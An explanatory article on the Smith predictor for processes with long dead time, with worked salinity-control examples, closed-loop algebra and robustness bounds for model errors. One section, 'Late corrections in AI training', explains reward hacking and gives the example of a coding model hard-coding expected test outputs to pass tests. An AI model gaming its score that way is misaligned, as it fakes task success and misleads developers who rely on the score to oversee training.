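# The Smith predictor and model-based compensation for long dead time

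## Why late feedback makes control difficult

A Smith predictor is a feedback controller for processes that respond late. It runs a model of the process so that it can act on a prediction before the real measurement arrives. Otto J. M. Smith, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed the scheme in 1957 for industrial plants, where material often has to travel some distance before an instrument can measure it. Engineers use the term "dead time" for the delay between a control action and its first effect on the measurement. Transport is the usual cause, but *Predictive Control*, a textbook chapter, also lists computation, communication between devices, and laboratory analysis away from the production line.

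People who train AI models face a similar delay. When they discover that a model has learned to game its score, they need time to fix the scoring. Whether Smith's idea has a useful counterpart there is an open question, and answering it requires some control theory first.

### A valve, a pipe and a sensor

In a simple example, water flows through a pipe at 2 metres per second. A valve at the near end doses brine into the water, which enters a small stirred tank 100 metres downstream, where a sensor measures the salinity. The water takes 50 seconds to cover that distance, so the sensor cannot detect a change at the valve any sooner. AIChE, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, uses the same length and speed to illustrate this kind of delay, called dead time.

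The process is everything from the valve to the sensor, and the controller is the device that sets the valve. An operator gives the controller a set point, which is the salinity the plant ought to have, and the controller acts on the error, which is the set point minus the measured salinity. A disturbance is any outside influence that moves the salinity, such as a change in the salinity of the incoming water. In the feedback loop, the valve changes the salinity, the measurement goes back to the controller, and the controller changes the valve again. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the same textbook, reduces the principle to increasing the input when the error is positive and decreasing it when the error is negative.

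A simple experiment shows how the process responds. An operator switches the controller off, opens the valve by one notch and records the sensor readings. If the salinity eventually settles 1 gram per litre higher, the gain, k, is 1 gram per litre per notch. The readings stay flat for the first 50 seconds, which is the dead time, θ. The salinity then climbs, quickly at first and then more slowly, because the new water has to displace the old water in the tank. This is a first-order response, and its time constant, τ, is the time it takes to cover 63% of its total change once it has begun. *Process Models* uses a mass balance to show that τ for a well-stirred tank equals the tank's volume divided by the flow. A 200-litre tank with a flow of 10 litres per second has a time constant of 20 seconds, so the sensor shows 63% of the final change 70 seconds after the valve moves.

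Dead time can also appear in a process without a pipe. If eight identical stirred tanks stand in a row, the concentration in the last one barely moves at first, because the new mixture has to pass through the other seven. *Process Models* fits the simple description above to such a row and gets an apparent dead time of 4.31 and an apparent time constant of 4.31, in units of one tank's time constant. With 32 tanks, the values are 24.67 and 8.90. So the "dead time" in an engineer's model often approximates many small lags, which matters for any controller that relies on the model.

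### PI and PID control

The simplest sensible controller makes its output proportional to the error. Proportional control leaves a permanent error, however, because the valve only stays open beyond its resting position as long as there is some error to hold it there. PI control cures this by adding a second term, proportional to the accumulated sum of past errors. As long as any error remains, the sum keeps changing and so does the valve, which means the loop can only come to rest at zero error. PID control adds a third term, proportional to the error's rate of change. In symbols, with u for the controller's output and e for the error:

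u(t) = Kc · ( e(t) + (1/Ti) · ∫ e dt + Td · de/dt )

Kc is the controller gain, Ti the integral time and Td the derivative time. A large Kc or a small Ti makes the controller more aggressive. According to *Introduction*, more than 95% of control loops in process plants use PID control, and most of those use only the P and I terms.

The derivative term predicts the error by extending its present slope Td seconds into the future. This prediction is unsuitable for long dead times because the measurement stays flat during the dead time, and a slope of zero predicts no change. The sensor's next readings depend on what the valve did earlier, as *Predictive Control* points out when comparing PID with Smith's scheme. *PID Control*, another chapter of the book, reports general agreement that derivative action does not help much when dead time dominates, although opinions differ on the merits of PID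 control for such processes.

### Transfer functions

Control engineers describe processes and controllers with transfer functions. The Laplace transform turns a signal in time into a function of a variable s, and a component's transfer function is the transform of its output divided by that of its input, when the component starts at rest. This turns calculus into algebra. Differentiating a signal multiplies its transform by s, integrating the signal divides its transform by s, and the transfer function of two components in series is the product of their individual transfer functions.

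Take the tank. If u is the concentration flowing in and y the concentration in the tank, the mass balance is τ · dy/dt = u − y. In transforms this reads τ·s·Y = U − Y, which gives Y/U = 1/(τs+1). The pipe is simpler still: its output is its input θ seconds ago, y(t) = u(t − θ), and the transform of that relation gives the transfer function exp(-s·θ). Multiplying the two together, and including the gain, gives the first-order-plus-delay process:

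P(s) = k · exp(-s·θ) / (τs + 1)

For the brine line this is exp(-50s)/(20s+1). Symbols vary from book to book. *Process Models* uses L for the dead time, T for the time constant, and τ for something else. In the same notation a PI controller is Kc·(1 + 1/(Ti·s)).

A transfer function also shows how a component changes a sine wave. Substituting s = iω, where i is the square root of −1 and ω is the wave's frequency in radians per second, gives a complex number. Its size is the factor by which the component amplifies the wave, and its angle is the phase shift in radians. For a dead time of θ, the size is always 1 and the angle is −ω·θ. A slow wave therefore leaves the pipe almost in step with the input and a fast one leaves many cycles late, but neither shrinks. MIT OpenCourseWare's *High Order Overdamped Processes* (2006) describes this as faithful transmission of the input and notes that it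 is an idealisation, because diffusion and dispersion blur a real pulse as it moves down a pipe.

### Correcting an error that is already corrected

Without the tank, the sensor sits at the end of the pipe and the arithmetic is easy. The salinity is 8 grams per litre and the set point is 10. Every 10 seconds, the controller reads the sensor and shifts the valve by half the current error, which makes it a crude integral controller.

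| Time (s) | Salinity at the sensor (g/L) | Salinity just after the valve (g/L) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 10 |
| 40 | 8 | 13 |
| 60 | 10 | 13.5 |
| 100 | 13.5 | 8.75 |
| 140 | 10.5 | 4.25 |
| 190 | 4.25 | 14.25 |

After 10 seconds the valve is in the right position, and if the controller stopped there, the sensor would read 10 from the sixtieth second onwards. But the sensor still reads 8, so the controller corrects for the same error of 2 again at 20, 30 and 40 seconds. By the time the sensor reads 10, at 60 seconds, the pipe is full of water that is too salty. The controller then overcorrects in the other direction. The initial error of 2 becomes an overshoot of 3.5, then an undershoot of 5.75, and the swings keep growing. Control Engineering's *Overcoming the deadtime dilemma* describes this behaviour in general terms. The controller applies ever larger corrections until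 the measurement begins to move, and by then it has overcompensated, perhaps badly enough to cause a larger error than the one it began with.

The integral term makes the overshoot hard to avoid. According to Siemens, which makes industrial controllers, the sum of errors grows too large while the proportional term appears to have no effect, and only a comparable error in the opposite direction can cancel the excess. In the brine example, the valve overshoots its correct setting by 3.5 and can come back down only while the sensor reads above 10.

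The controller has no record of what is in the pipe. *Process Models* explains this using the state of a system, which is the information about the past needed to predict the system's future when the future inputs are known. For a pure dead time, the state is the history of inputs over the last θ seconds. A PI controller works from the present error and its running sum, neither of which distinguishes corrections still in transit from those that have already arrived.

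The usual remedy is to make smaller corrections. If the controller in the example shifts the valve by a tenth of the error instead of half, the salinity rises smoothly and peaks at about 10.03, but it takes about 170 seconds to close 95% of the gap. The original controller would do that in 50 seconds if the pipe were so short that each correction showed up at the next reading. In this loop, shifting the valve by more than roughly 0.35 of the error makes the swings grow, however good the sensor and valve are.

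Negative feedback works because the correction opposes the error. But if the delay around the loop amounts to half a cycle at some frequency, the correction arrives after the error has changed sign and pushes in the same direction as the error. An oscillation at that frequency then continues if the loop returns it at full size, and grows if the loop returns it any larger. Engineers call the proportional gain that just sustains the oscillation the ultimate gain. For the brine line with its tank back in place, the ultimate gain is about 1.4 and the oscillation period is about 132 seconds. Shortening the pipe from 100 metres to 10 raises the ultimate gain to about 6.9.

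### When dead time counts as long

The difficulty caused by dead time depends on its length relative to the time constant. Fifty seconds is long for a tank that responds in 20 seconds but trivial for a furnace that takes three hours. *Process Models* uses the normalised dead time, θ/(θ + τ), as a rough measure of how difficult a process is to control. It ranges from 0 for a process with no dead time to 1 for a bare pipe. The brine line with its tank has a value of 0.71. MathWorks, the maker of the engineering software MATLAB, uses an example with a similar value of 0.70, based on a dead time of 93.9 seconds and a time constant of 40.2 seconds, and calls it representative of many chemical processes.

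Control gets worse gradually as dead time increases, with no sharp threshold. The Chemical Engineer's *Practical Process Control Part 28* estimates that when the dead time is half the time constant, the engineer must cut the controller gain by about 50% to avoid oscillation, and the loop then takes twice as long to respond. A reasonable definition of "long" dead time is one that exceeds the dominant time constant, which is when classical PID tuning generally becomes unsatisfactory according to Veronesi's *Performance Improvement Of Smith Predictor Through Automatic Computation Of Dead Time*, published by the controller manufacturer Yokogawa.

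*Control system for use in control of loops with dead time*, a patent Smith filed in 1960, records an older rule of thumb that the permissible gain of a proportional controller is the largest time constant divided by the dead time. For the brine line, that is 20/50, or 0.4. This is a severe restriction, because with a process gain of 1, a proportional controller with a gain of 0.4 leaves 1/(1 + 0.4), or about 71%, of any set-point change uncorrected, and the integral term has to correct this remainder slowly. *PID Control* gives an example of a process with a dead time of 4 and a time constant of 2. The rule would allow a gain of 0.5, but the chapter's PI controller uses only 0.2.

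Control Engineering's *How to control processes with large dead times* recommends first trying to reduce the dead time, perhaps just by moving the probe closer to the valve. Smith gave similar advice for his leading example, a plant that blends two oils to a target viscosity and measures the viscosity near the far end of a mixing section. He suggested mixing the oils vigorously at a single point, measuring there, and keeping the flow distance as small as possible. But he noted that even the best piping may leave too much dead time, and that heat exchangers and rolling mills have the same problem. In a rolling mill, the thickness gauge is some distance beyond the rollers, so the delay depends on the speed of the sheet.

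### Smith's proposal

Smith published his answer, "Closer Control of Loops with Dead Time", in *Chemical Engineering Progress* in 1957, and wrote about the subject again in the *ISA Journal* in 1959. He proposed that the controller act on the output of a process model without the dead time, so that each control action has an immediate predicted effect. When the real measurement arrives, the scheme subtracts the prediction for that moment from the full model, which includes the dead time. It then feeds the difference back as an estimate of the disturbances.

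In the brine example, the prediction would have reached 10 as soon as the valve did, so the controller would not have repeated its corrections. The sensor would still show no change for 50 seconds because of the dead time.

In 1960 the hardware was awkward to build because the controller has to store a signal and release it θ seconds later. Smith's patent suggests magnetic tape recorders for long delays and also describes a rotating disc full of pegs. The incoming signal pushes each peg along its axis, and a mechanical feeler reads the peg's position later in the rotation. A computer now does this by keeping a short list of past values.

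### Late corrections in AI training

Developers train many AI models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more likely. That number is usually a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for what the designers want. For example, the designers of a coding model want programs that work, and the proxy reward may be the share of automated tests that a program passes.

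A reward exploit, also called reward hacking, is a behaviour that earns high proxy reward without doing the intended task. For example, a program would exploit the coding score if it recognised the test inputs and printed the expected answers without computing them. The training algorithm adjusts the model towards such programs just as it does towards programs that do the task, because both get the same score.

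An exploit may go unnoticed for a while because it raises the score, just as real success would. Someone has to read the model's attempts or run a separate check to find out why the score rose. The developers then write a patch, which is a change to the reward, the environment or the training data meant to stop the exploit from raising the score. They might add hidden tests with fresh inputs, or a check that rejects programs with hard-coded answers. Writing the patch and putting it into the training run both take time. The correction delay is the total time from the exploit's appearance until a patch takes effect.

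## Building a Smith predictor step by step

An engineer builds a Smith predictor from an ordinary controller and a model that simulates the process. Mirkin (2024), in *Time Delays in Control Systems*, calls the ordinary controller the primary controller. The engineer first measures the process, then designs the primary controller for a version of the process without dead time. Next, the engineer runs the model both with and without its delay, and finally combines the two model outputs with the measurement into one feedback signal.

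If the brine line is shortened to 40 metres, the water takes 20 seconds to reach the tank, which is also the tank's time constant. With time measured in units of 20 seconds, the process is exp(-s)/(s+1), and its gain, time constant and dead time are all 1. Grimholt and Skogestad analyse the Smith predictor on this process in *Should we forget the Smith Predictor?*, using the controller settings given below.

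### Measuring the process

The model needs a gain, a time constant and a dead time. The valve experiment on the brine line gives all three, but some plants cannot run without control for that long. For these plants, *The SIMC Method for Smooth PID Controller Tuning* (Skogestad and Grimholt, 2012) describes a test that uses a proportional controller. The engineer changes the set point and adjusts the controller gain until the output overshoots by about 30%. The engineer then calculates the model from the height and time of the first peak and the depth of the dip that follows.

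If a detailed model of the plant already exists, the engineer can simplify it with the "half rule" that Skogestad and Grimholt use. The rule adds half of the largest omitted time constant to the dead time and the other half to the time constant that is kept. It adds all the smaller time constants to the dead time. For example, two tanks in series with time constants of 1 and 0.2 become one tank with a time constant of 1.1 and a dead time of 0.1.

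The fitted model depends somewhat on the method. For a simulated process with seven lags and no transport delay, the half rule gives a dead time of 1.47 and a time constant of 2.5, while the test with the proportional controller gives 1.67 and 3.00. Both models follow the true step response well, but their dead times differ by about 14%. This difference matters little for tuning a PI controller but may matter a good deal for a Smith predictor, which depends much more directly on the dead time.

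An engineer with a good record of valve positions and sensor readings can also fit the dead time by computer. Wafi (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation*, feeds the recorded inputs to the model and adjusts its delay to reduce the squared difference between the model's output and the recorded output. This works only if the inputs vary enough to identify the delay, and Wafi's guarantee that the fit converges also assumes that the rest of the model is exact.

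### Designing the primary controller

The engineer first writes the process as G·exp(-s·θ), where θ is the dead time and G is the rest of the process. In the example, G is 1/(s+1), the tank without its pipe. The engineer then designs a controller K for G alone, using any method that suits a process without dead time.

*Predictive Control* gives a convenient recipe for a PI controller. The engineer chooses a closed-loop time constant, τc, which is the time constant the finished loop should have, and sets

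Kc = τ / (k·τc) and Ti = τ

With these settings the controller's numerator cancels the lag of the tank:

K·G = [τ/(k·τc)] · [(τs + 1)/(τs)] · [k/(τs + 1)] = 1/(τc·s)

This leaves a pure integrator, and closing a feedback loop around it gives 1/(τc·s + 1), a first-order response with the chosen time constant τc. With τc = 0.3 in the example, the controller gain is 1/0.3, or about 3.33, and the integral time is 1. The finished loop should respond more than three times as fast as the tank alone.

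The worked example in MathWorks' *Control of Processes with Long Dead Time* reaches the same result by a different method. It uses the company's tuning software to design a PI controller with a given speed and stability margin, and the software returns an integral time of 40.2 seconds, exactly the process time constant.

The primary controller does not have to cancel the lag. *Predictive Control* also designs one for 1/(s+1) by specifying the frequency and damping of the delay-free loop, which gives a gain of 1.8 and an integral time of 0.45. K need not be a PI controller either. Wafi trains a neural network by reinforcement learning to control a simulated process without dead time, then places it inside a Smith predictor for a process with dead time.

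### Running the model with and without its delay

The controller's computer simulates G, feeding the simulation the same signal u that it sends to the valve. The simulation's output is m(t). In the brine line, m is the salinity in an imaginary tank directly behind the valve. The computer also stores recent values of m so it can look up m(t − θ), the value from one dead time ago. This older value is the output of the full model, including the pipe, and should match the sensor's current reading if the model is correct.

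In a digital controller, the delay is a whole number of sampling intervals. *Predictor-Based Time Delay Control of A Hex-Jet Unmanned Aerial Vehicle* (2025) uses the scheme in an aircraft's rotation-rate controller and writes the predictor as G(z) − G(z)·z^(−h), where z^(−h) means "the value h samples ago". For the brine example with 100 samples per unit of time, h is 100. At every sample the computer

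1. reads the sensor, y;
2. calculates the feedback signal, f = y − (m from 100 samples ago) + (m now);
3. subtracts f from the set point to get the error, and passes the error to the PI controller, which sets u;
4. updates the model: the next m is 0.99 times the present m plus 0.01 times u.

The last line is the tank's mass balance, computed in small time steps. The predictor adds one multiplication, one addition and a list of 100 numbers to an ordinary PI controller.

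### What the feedback signal contains

Everything particular to Smith's scheme is in the second step of that list:

f(t) = y(t) − m(t − θ) + m(t)

The difference y(t) − m(t − θ) is the sensor reading minus the reading the model predicts for time t. If the model is perfect and nothing disturbs the process, the difference is zero and the controller acts on m alone, which responds to the valve without dead time. A nonzero difference comes from a disturbance, sensor noise, or an error in the model.

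The same sum can also be grouped as y(t) + [m(t) − m(t − θ)]. The first term is the present measurement, and the bracketed term is the predicted effect of the control actions from the last θ units of time, which the sensor cannot show yet. *Predictive Control* therefore describes the scheme as a PI controller that subtracts the effects of its own past actions from the error.

Suppose the model is perfect, there is no disturbance, and the operator raises the set point by 1 gram per litre at time 0. All values below are changes from the starting condition.

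| Time | Valve, u | Model without delay, m(t) | Model with delay, m(t − 1) | Sensor, y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.86 | 0.63 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.12 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 1.08 | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.3 | 1.03 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 1.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

To fill the tank with salt quickly, the valve first opens more than three times as far as its final position, then closes toward that position as m approaches the set point. By the time the sensor reading first changes, at time 1, the valve is within about 8% of its final position. The reading reaches 63% of the change at 1.3 and 95% at about 1.9, without overshoot. The last two columns are equal throughout, so the correction from the measurement is always zero.

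### The closed loop

The algebra shows that this holds for any K and G. Let R, U, Y, M and F be the transforms of the set point, the valve signal, the measurement, the undelayed model output and the feedback signal. The model gives

M = G·U

and with a perfect model and no disturbance, the process gives the same thing one dead time later:

Y = G·exp(-s·θ)·U = exp(-s·θ)·M

Put this into the feedback signal, and the first two terms cancel:

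F = Y − exp(-s·θ)·M + M = M = G·U

The primary controller acts on the set point minus the feedback signal:

U = K·(R − F) = K·R − K·G·U

Collecting the terms in U gives

U = K/(1 + K·G) · R

and passing U through the process gives the closed loop:

Y = K·G/(1 + K·G) · exp(-s·θ) · R

The fraction is the closed loop K would give on a process without dead time, and the exponential delays its response by θ. In the example, K·G is 1/(0.3s), so the closed loop is exp(-s)/(0.3s + 1), shown in the last column of the table. *Predictive Control* simulates a process with a time constant of 1 and dead times of 1 and 8, with the same primary controller for both. The two set-point responses have the same shape, but the second starts 7 time units later.

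A loop's stability depends on the denominator of its transfer function. Each value of s that makes the denominator zero, called a characteristic root, contributes a term proportional to exp(s·t) to the response. The term dies away if the real part of s is negative and grows if it is positive. With a plain controller the denominator is 1 + K·G·exp(-s·θ), and the exponential gives it infinitely many roots. With the Smith predictor the denominator is 1 + K·G, which, as *Analysis and controller-design of time-delay systems using TDS-CONTROL* (2023) points out, leaves only finitely many roots to check. The example has one root, at −3.33.

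The dead time therefore drops out of the characteristic equation but still delays the response. This requires an exact model, so that the delayed terms cancel in the feedback signal. If the model is inexact, part of the exponential returns to the denominator and the loop can become unstable again. The algebra also assumes that the process settles on its own. If it doesn't, a deviation can grow inside the real process even though the terms cancel in the equations.

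### The same controller without the predictor

If the same PI controller, with a gain of 3.33 and an integral time of 1, is connected directly to the sensor, the loop becomes exp(-s)/(0.3s), an integrator with a gain of 3.33 followed by a dead time of 1. An integrator delays every sine wave by a quarter of a cycle, or π/2 radians, and a dead time of 1 delays a wave of frequency ω by ω radians. These delays total half a cycle when ω is π/2. At that frequency, an integrator with gain g multiplies the wave's amplitude by g/(π/2), so the loop is stable only if g is below π/2, or about 1.57.

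The gain of 3.33 is more than twice the limit. Solving 0.3s + exp(-s) = 0 numerically gives a pair of roots near 0.55 ± 1.86i, so the salinity oscillates with a period of about 3.4 time units, and each swing is about six times as large as the one a cycle earlier.

A PI controller without a predictor has to stay well below the limit. In *PID tuning using the SIMC rule*, Skogestad recommends settings for tight control that give a loop gain of 0.5/θ, and reports that the gain could roughly triple before the loop became unstable. That agrees with the calculation here, since π/2 divided by 0.5 is 3.14. In the example, these settings give a controller gain of 0.5 instead of 3.33.

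### Other ways of drawing the structure

An engineer can fold the model into the controller and treat the result as a single block, C, which takes the ordinary error and produces u:

C = K / (1 + K·G·(1 − exp(-s·θ)))

For the example this comes to (s + 1)/(0.3s + 1 − exp(-s)).

Skogestad and Grimholt derive the same controller without drawing a predictor. They write down the response they want, exp(-s·θ)/(τc·s + 1), and solve the ordinary feedback equation for the controller that produces it. For a first-order process, the solution is (τs + 1)/(k·(τc·s + 1 − exp(-s·θ))), which is a Smith predictor. They keep the unavoidable dead time in the desired response because leaving it out would put a factor of exp(+s·θ) into the controller, which would then need sensor readings from θ units of time in the future.

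Internal model control is another equivalent form. Here the only feedback is the surprise, y(t) − m(t − θ), and the undelayed model moves inside the controller. Writing D for the transform of the surprise, the Smith predictor's equation U = K·(R − D − G·U) rearranges to

U = Q·(R − D), with Q = K/(1 + K·G)

In the example Q is (s + 1)/(0.3s + 1), the inverse of the tank combined with a lag of 0.3. This form makes it easy to see that a perfect model leaves no feedback, because D is zero and the valve follows a fixed calculation from the set point. It also makes tuning simple. *Internal model control* (Rivera, Morari and Skogestad, 1986) derived PID settings for many common process models in this way, leaving only the closed-loop time constant to choose.

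### Limits that remain with a perfect model

The predictor works so well for set-point changes because the controller receives them immediately. But the model has no information about a disturbance until the sensor reading changes, and any correction then takes another dead time to affect that reading.

If the disturbance acts right at the measurement, the dead time only delays the correction. Suppose a disturbance just in front of the sensor suddenly raises its reading by 1. The controller responds immediately, but the reading stays 1 too high for one time unit, and the deviation then shrinks with the loop's time constant of 0.3. MathWorks' example adds a filter to the prediction error. To remove disturbances perfectly, this filter would have to be exp(+s·θ), a negative delay, which nobody can build.

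Disturbances that enter further upstream, which engineers call load disturbances, take longer to remove. Let the incoming water become 1 gram per litre saltier at time 0. The closed-loop response to such a disturbance is

G·exp(-s·θ) · (1 − K·G/(1 + K·G) · exp(-s·θ))

| Time | Deviation at the sensor (g/L) | Valve, u |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.63 | −0.96 |
| 3 | 0.38 | −1.00 |
| 4 | 0.14 | −1.00 |
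| 5 | 0.05 | −1.00 |

The saltier water reaches the tank at time 1. The controller reacts as soon as the sensor reading begins to rise, but the corrected water does not arrive until time 2, so until then the salinity climbs as it would with no controller. The deviation peaks at about 0.65, then falls by a factor of about 2.7 per time unit. This is the tank's own rate, with a time constant of 1, although the loop was designed for a time constant of 0.3.

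Recovery is slow because the valve, as its column shows, closes by one notch and never goes any further. That cancels the extra salt in the incoming water, but the excess that accumulated before the correction arrived is still in the tank and washes out at the tank's natural speed. Removing it faster would take water that is temporarily too fresh. In the formula, the factor G at the front carries the lag of the process into the response whatever K is, which is why Grimholt and Skogestad conclude that the original scheme recovers slowly from load disturbances. With a time constant of 20 dead times, a set-point change could still be 95% complete within two dead times, but a load disturbance would need about 60 dead times to fade to 5% of its peak.

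*Predictive Control* gives the deviation added up over time, for a load disturbance of size 1 and this kind of primary controller, as k·(θ + τc), or 1.3 in the example. Reducing τc shrinks its contribution of 0.3 but makes the loop less robust. The remaining 1.0 comes from the dead time, and no controller setting changes it.

A small τc has a second drawback even when the model is perfect, because the valve responds to sensor noise as it would in a loop without dead time. In the example, the valve amplifies fast fluctuations in the reading by a factor of up to 3.33.

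Part of the trouble with load disturbances is that the measurement never corrects the model itself. Only the valve signal drives the simulated tank, so extra salt in the incoming water never enters the simulation, and the scheme just adds the discrepancy to the model's output. State estimators avoid this by continually adjusting the model's internal values to fit the measurements. *Optimal Estimation with Sensor Delay* (Cao, Cowan and Freudenberg, 2022) shows that a subtle modification makes a controller with a state estimator closely resemble a Smith predictor. The modified controller shares several of the Smith predictor's limitations, including its failure on most open-loop unstable processes, while the unmodified one alleviates them.

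## Testing how much model error the predictor tolerates

The dead time drops out of the stability calculation only if the model is exact, and real models never are. The actual dead time changes with flow speed, and the two fitting methods described earlier gave dead times 14% apart for the same process. Before trusting a design, an engineer therefore has to work out how much model error the loop can tolerate without becoming unstable.

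### The stability equation with an inexact model

Let P be the real process, including its dead time. The model is still G·exp(-s·θ), and E is the difference between the two:

E = P − G·exp(-s·θ)

The feedback signal then becomes

F = P·U − G·exp(-s·θ)·U + G·U = (G + E)·U

The engineer designed the primary controller for G, but it now has to control G + E. Putting F into U = K·(R − F) and collecting the terms in U gives

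(1 + K·G + K·E)·U = K·R

The loop is stable if every root of 1 + K·G + K·E = 0 has a negative real part. E contains the exponentials of both dead times, so the equation again has infinitely many roots. Wafi makes it manageable by splitting it into two factors:

1 + K·G + K·E = (1 + K·G)·(1 + M), with M = K·E/(1 + K·G)

The roots of 1 + K·G = 0 are the closed-loop poles when the model is perfect, and the engineer has already made them stable. Any new instability must come from the roots of 1 + M = 0.

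It follows that the loop is stable if the size of M is below 1 at every frequency, a check called the small-gain test. If the model error grows gradually from zero to its full value, the roots move continuously, so the loop can become unstable only if a root crosses from negative to positive real part. At the crossing, s = iω and M would have to equal −1, which is impossible while its size stays below 1. Wafi's version of the theorem requires that the process and the model are both stable on their own.

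A loop that passes the test is stable, but one that fails may still be stable, because M can exceed 1 in magnitude without ever equalling −1.

It is easier to apply with the error written as a fraction of the model. Let ε = E/(G·exp(-s·θ)) be that relative error, and let H = K·G/(1 + K·G) be the closed loop the engineer designed, without its dead time. Then M = H·exp(-s·θ)·ε. A dead time leaves the size of a wave unchanged, so the test becomes

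|H(iω)|·|ε(iω)| < 1 at every frequency ω

In the running example (gain, time constant and dead time all 1, closed-loop time constant τc = 0.3), H is 1/(0.3s + 1). Its magnitude is about 1 at low frequencies and falls to one half at a frequency of about 5.8. The predictor therefore tolerates large model errors at high frequencies, but the model must be roughly right at low ones.

### Errors in gain and time constant

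If the real gain is 20% higher than the model's, ε is 0.2 at every frequency. H never exceeds 1 in the example, so any gain error below 100% passes the test. Solving the stability equation directly gives an upper limit of +125%, where the real gain is 2.25 times the model's. The lower limit is −100%, where the valve has no effect.

The time constant matters even less. If the real tank has a time constant of a instead of 1, the relative error is (1 − a)·s/(a·s + 1), and the largest value of |H|·|ε| over all frequencies is |1 − a|/(a + 0.3). This is below 1 for every a above 0.35, so the real tank can be almost three times as fast as the model, or slower by any factor, without destabilising the loop.

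This tolerance doesn't carry over to every process. In *Influence of Time-Delay Mismatch on Robustness and Performance*, Keviczky and Bányász found a general rule for dead-time errors but none for time-constant errors, because the effect of time-constant errors depends strongly on the process.

### Errors in dead time

Let Δθ be the real dead time minus the modelled one. With everything else exact, the relative error is exp(-s·Δθ) − 1, which is the difference between a wave and a copy of it shifted by Δθ. Its size is

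|ε(iω)| = 2·|sin(ω·Δθ/2)|

The relative error is close to zero for slow waves, because a small shift hardly changes them. It rises with frequency and reaches 2, or 200%, when Δθ equals half a period, where the wave and its shifted copy have opposite signs. Even a 1% dead-time error therefore produces a 200% relative error at some frequency, and the design is safe only if H is already small there.

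The quickest way to use this test is to replace 2·|sin(x/2)| by |x|, which is never smaller. The test then requires |Δθ|·ω·|H(iω)| to stay below 1. In the example, ω·|H| rises towards 1/0.3 as the frequency increases, so the loop is stable if the dead-time error is below 0.3. For this kind of design the bound is always τc, so a faster loop requires a more accurate value for the dead time. Keviczky and Bányász arrive at the same limit for a closely related controller.

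Keeping the sine and checking each frequency separately gives a better answer, about 0.44 in the example. The constraint is tightest at a frequency of about 4.5. Repeating the calculation for other speeds gives 1.48·τc each time, and this result does not depend on the dead time.

Neither bound gives the exact limits. Grimholt and Skogestad calculated those for the same loop and found that it becomes unstable when the dead-time error lies in any of three ranges:

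- from −0.66 to −0.45
- from 0.48 to 0.85
- above 1.38

Solving the stability equation independently gives the same limits to within about 0.03. The simple bound of 0.30 thus gives away about a third of the true tolerance, while the frequency-by-frequency test comes within 0.01 of the nearest instability. That close agreement depends on the speed of the loop, as the same calculation for other values of τc shows:

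| Closed-loop time constant, τc | Simple bound | Frequency-by-frequency test | Actual stable range around zero error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | ±1.0 | ±1.48 | −1 to 2.35 |
| 0.5 | ±0.5 | ±0.74 | −1 to 1.63 |
| 0.3 | ±0.3 | ±0.44 | −0.45 to 0.48 |
| 0.2 | ±0.2 | ±0.30 | −0.32 to 0.30 |

An error of −1 is the lowest possible value because it means the real process has no dead time. For slow loops, both tests are conservative, and a dead time that is too long causes problems only when it exceeds the test's limit by more than half. For fast loops, the tests leave almost no margin.

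### Several errors at once

In a plant, the model's gain and dead time are usually both slightly wrong. Larsson and Hägglund point out in *Robustness Margins Separating Process Dynamics Uncertainties* that separate margins for each error don't cover this case. In the example, a gain error of +20% and a dead-time error of +0.42 are each harmless alone. Together they make the loop unstable, because the higher gain narrows the stable range of dead-time errors from between −0.45 and 0.48 to between −0.38 and 0.39.

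The small-gain test handles the combination without difficulty. If the real gain is (1 + δ) times the modelled one, the condition is

|H(iω)|·|(1 + δ)·exp(-iω·Δθ) − 1| < 1

Often the engineer knows only the maximum size of the relative error at each frequency, not its phase. The test is then no longer overcautious, because if it fails, some error of the permitted size has the phase that makes M equal −1. *Robust Smith-Predictor Controller for Uncertain Delay Systems* gives necessary and sufficient conditions of this type and applies them to first-order processes with simultaneous errors in gain, time constant and dead time.

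### Why a model with too much dead time can destabilise the loop

An ordinary PI or PID loop becomes unstable only when the real dead time is longer than expected, but a fast Smith predictor can also become unstable when the real dead time is shorter than the modelled one.

Suppose the model has a dead time of 1 time unit and the real process responds after 0.5. The controller opens the valve. After 0.5 time units the salinity at the sensor rises, but the delayed model output is still flat, so the feedback signal contains a rise that looks like a disturbance. The controller closes the valve to remove it. After another 0.5 time units the delayed model output also rises, the difference disappears, and the controller has to undo its correction, which has already produced another false disturbance. If the real dead time is longer than the modelled one, the same happens with the signs reversed.

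Whether these false disturbances grow depends on their frequency. In the example, the loop is most vulnerable near a frequency of 5.1, or a period of about 1.23. The false disturbance is the difference between a wave and its shifted copy, so at this frequency it is largest when the dead-time error is half a period, about 0.62, in either direction. Both of the narrower unstable ranges include an error of this size.

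This also explains why increasing the error can make an unstable loop stable again. When the error approaches a full period, the wave and its copy line up again and the false disturbance at that frequency nearly vanishes. The loop is unstable with an error of 0.6, for instance, but stable with an error of 1.2. Beyond about 1.38, a different, slower oscillation takes over, with a period of nearly 8, because the feedback arrives too late.

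Keviczky and Bányász found that deliberately overestimating the dead time in the model helps slightly. The best overestimate was under 25% and improved their robustness measure by less than 5%. Larger overestimates reduced it again, and a fast loop tolerates little overestimation.

### Good margins with a small delay margin

Control engineers traditionally judge robustness by the gain margin and the phase margin. Both come from the loop function L, the transfer function of the complete controller times that of the process. For the example, L = exp(-s)/(0.3s + 1 − exp(-s)). The loop is on the edge of instability when L equals −1 at some frequency. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop gain can rise before this happens. The phase margin is the extra phase shift that would cause it at a crossover frequency, where L has magnitude 1.

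The example has a gain margin of 2.25 and a phase margin of 62 degrees. These look comfortable; Mirkin calls even 2 and 60 degrees respectable. The delay margin is the smallest change in dead time that makes a stable loop unstable. A standard formula calculates it by dividing the phase margin in radians by the crossover frequency, which gives 1.08/0.80, or about 1.36. The true delay margin is 0.45, a third of that.

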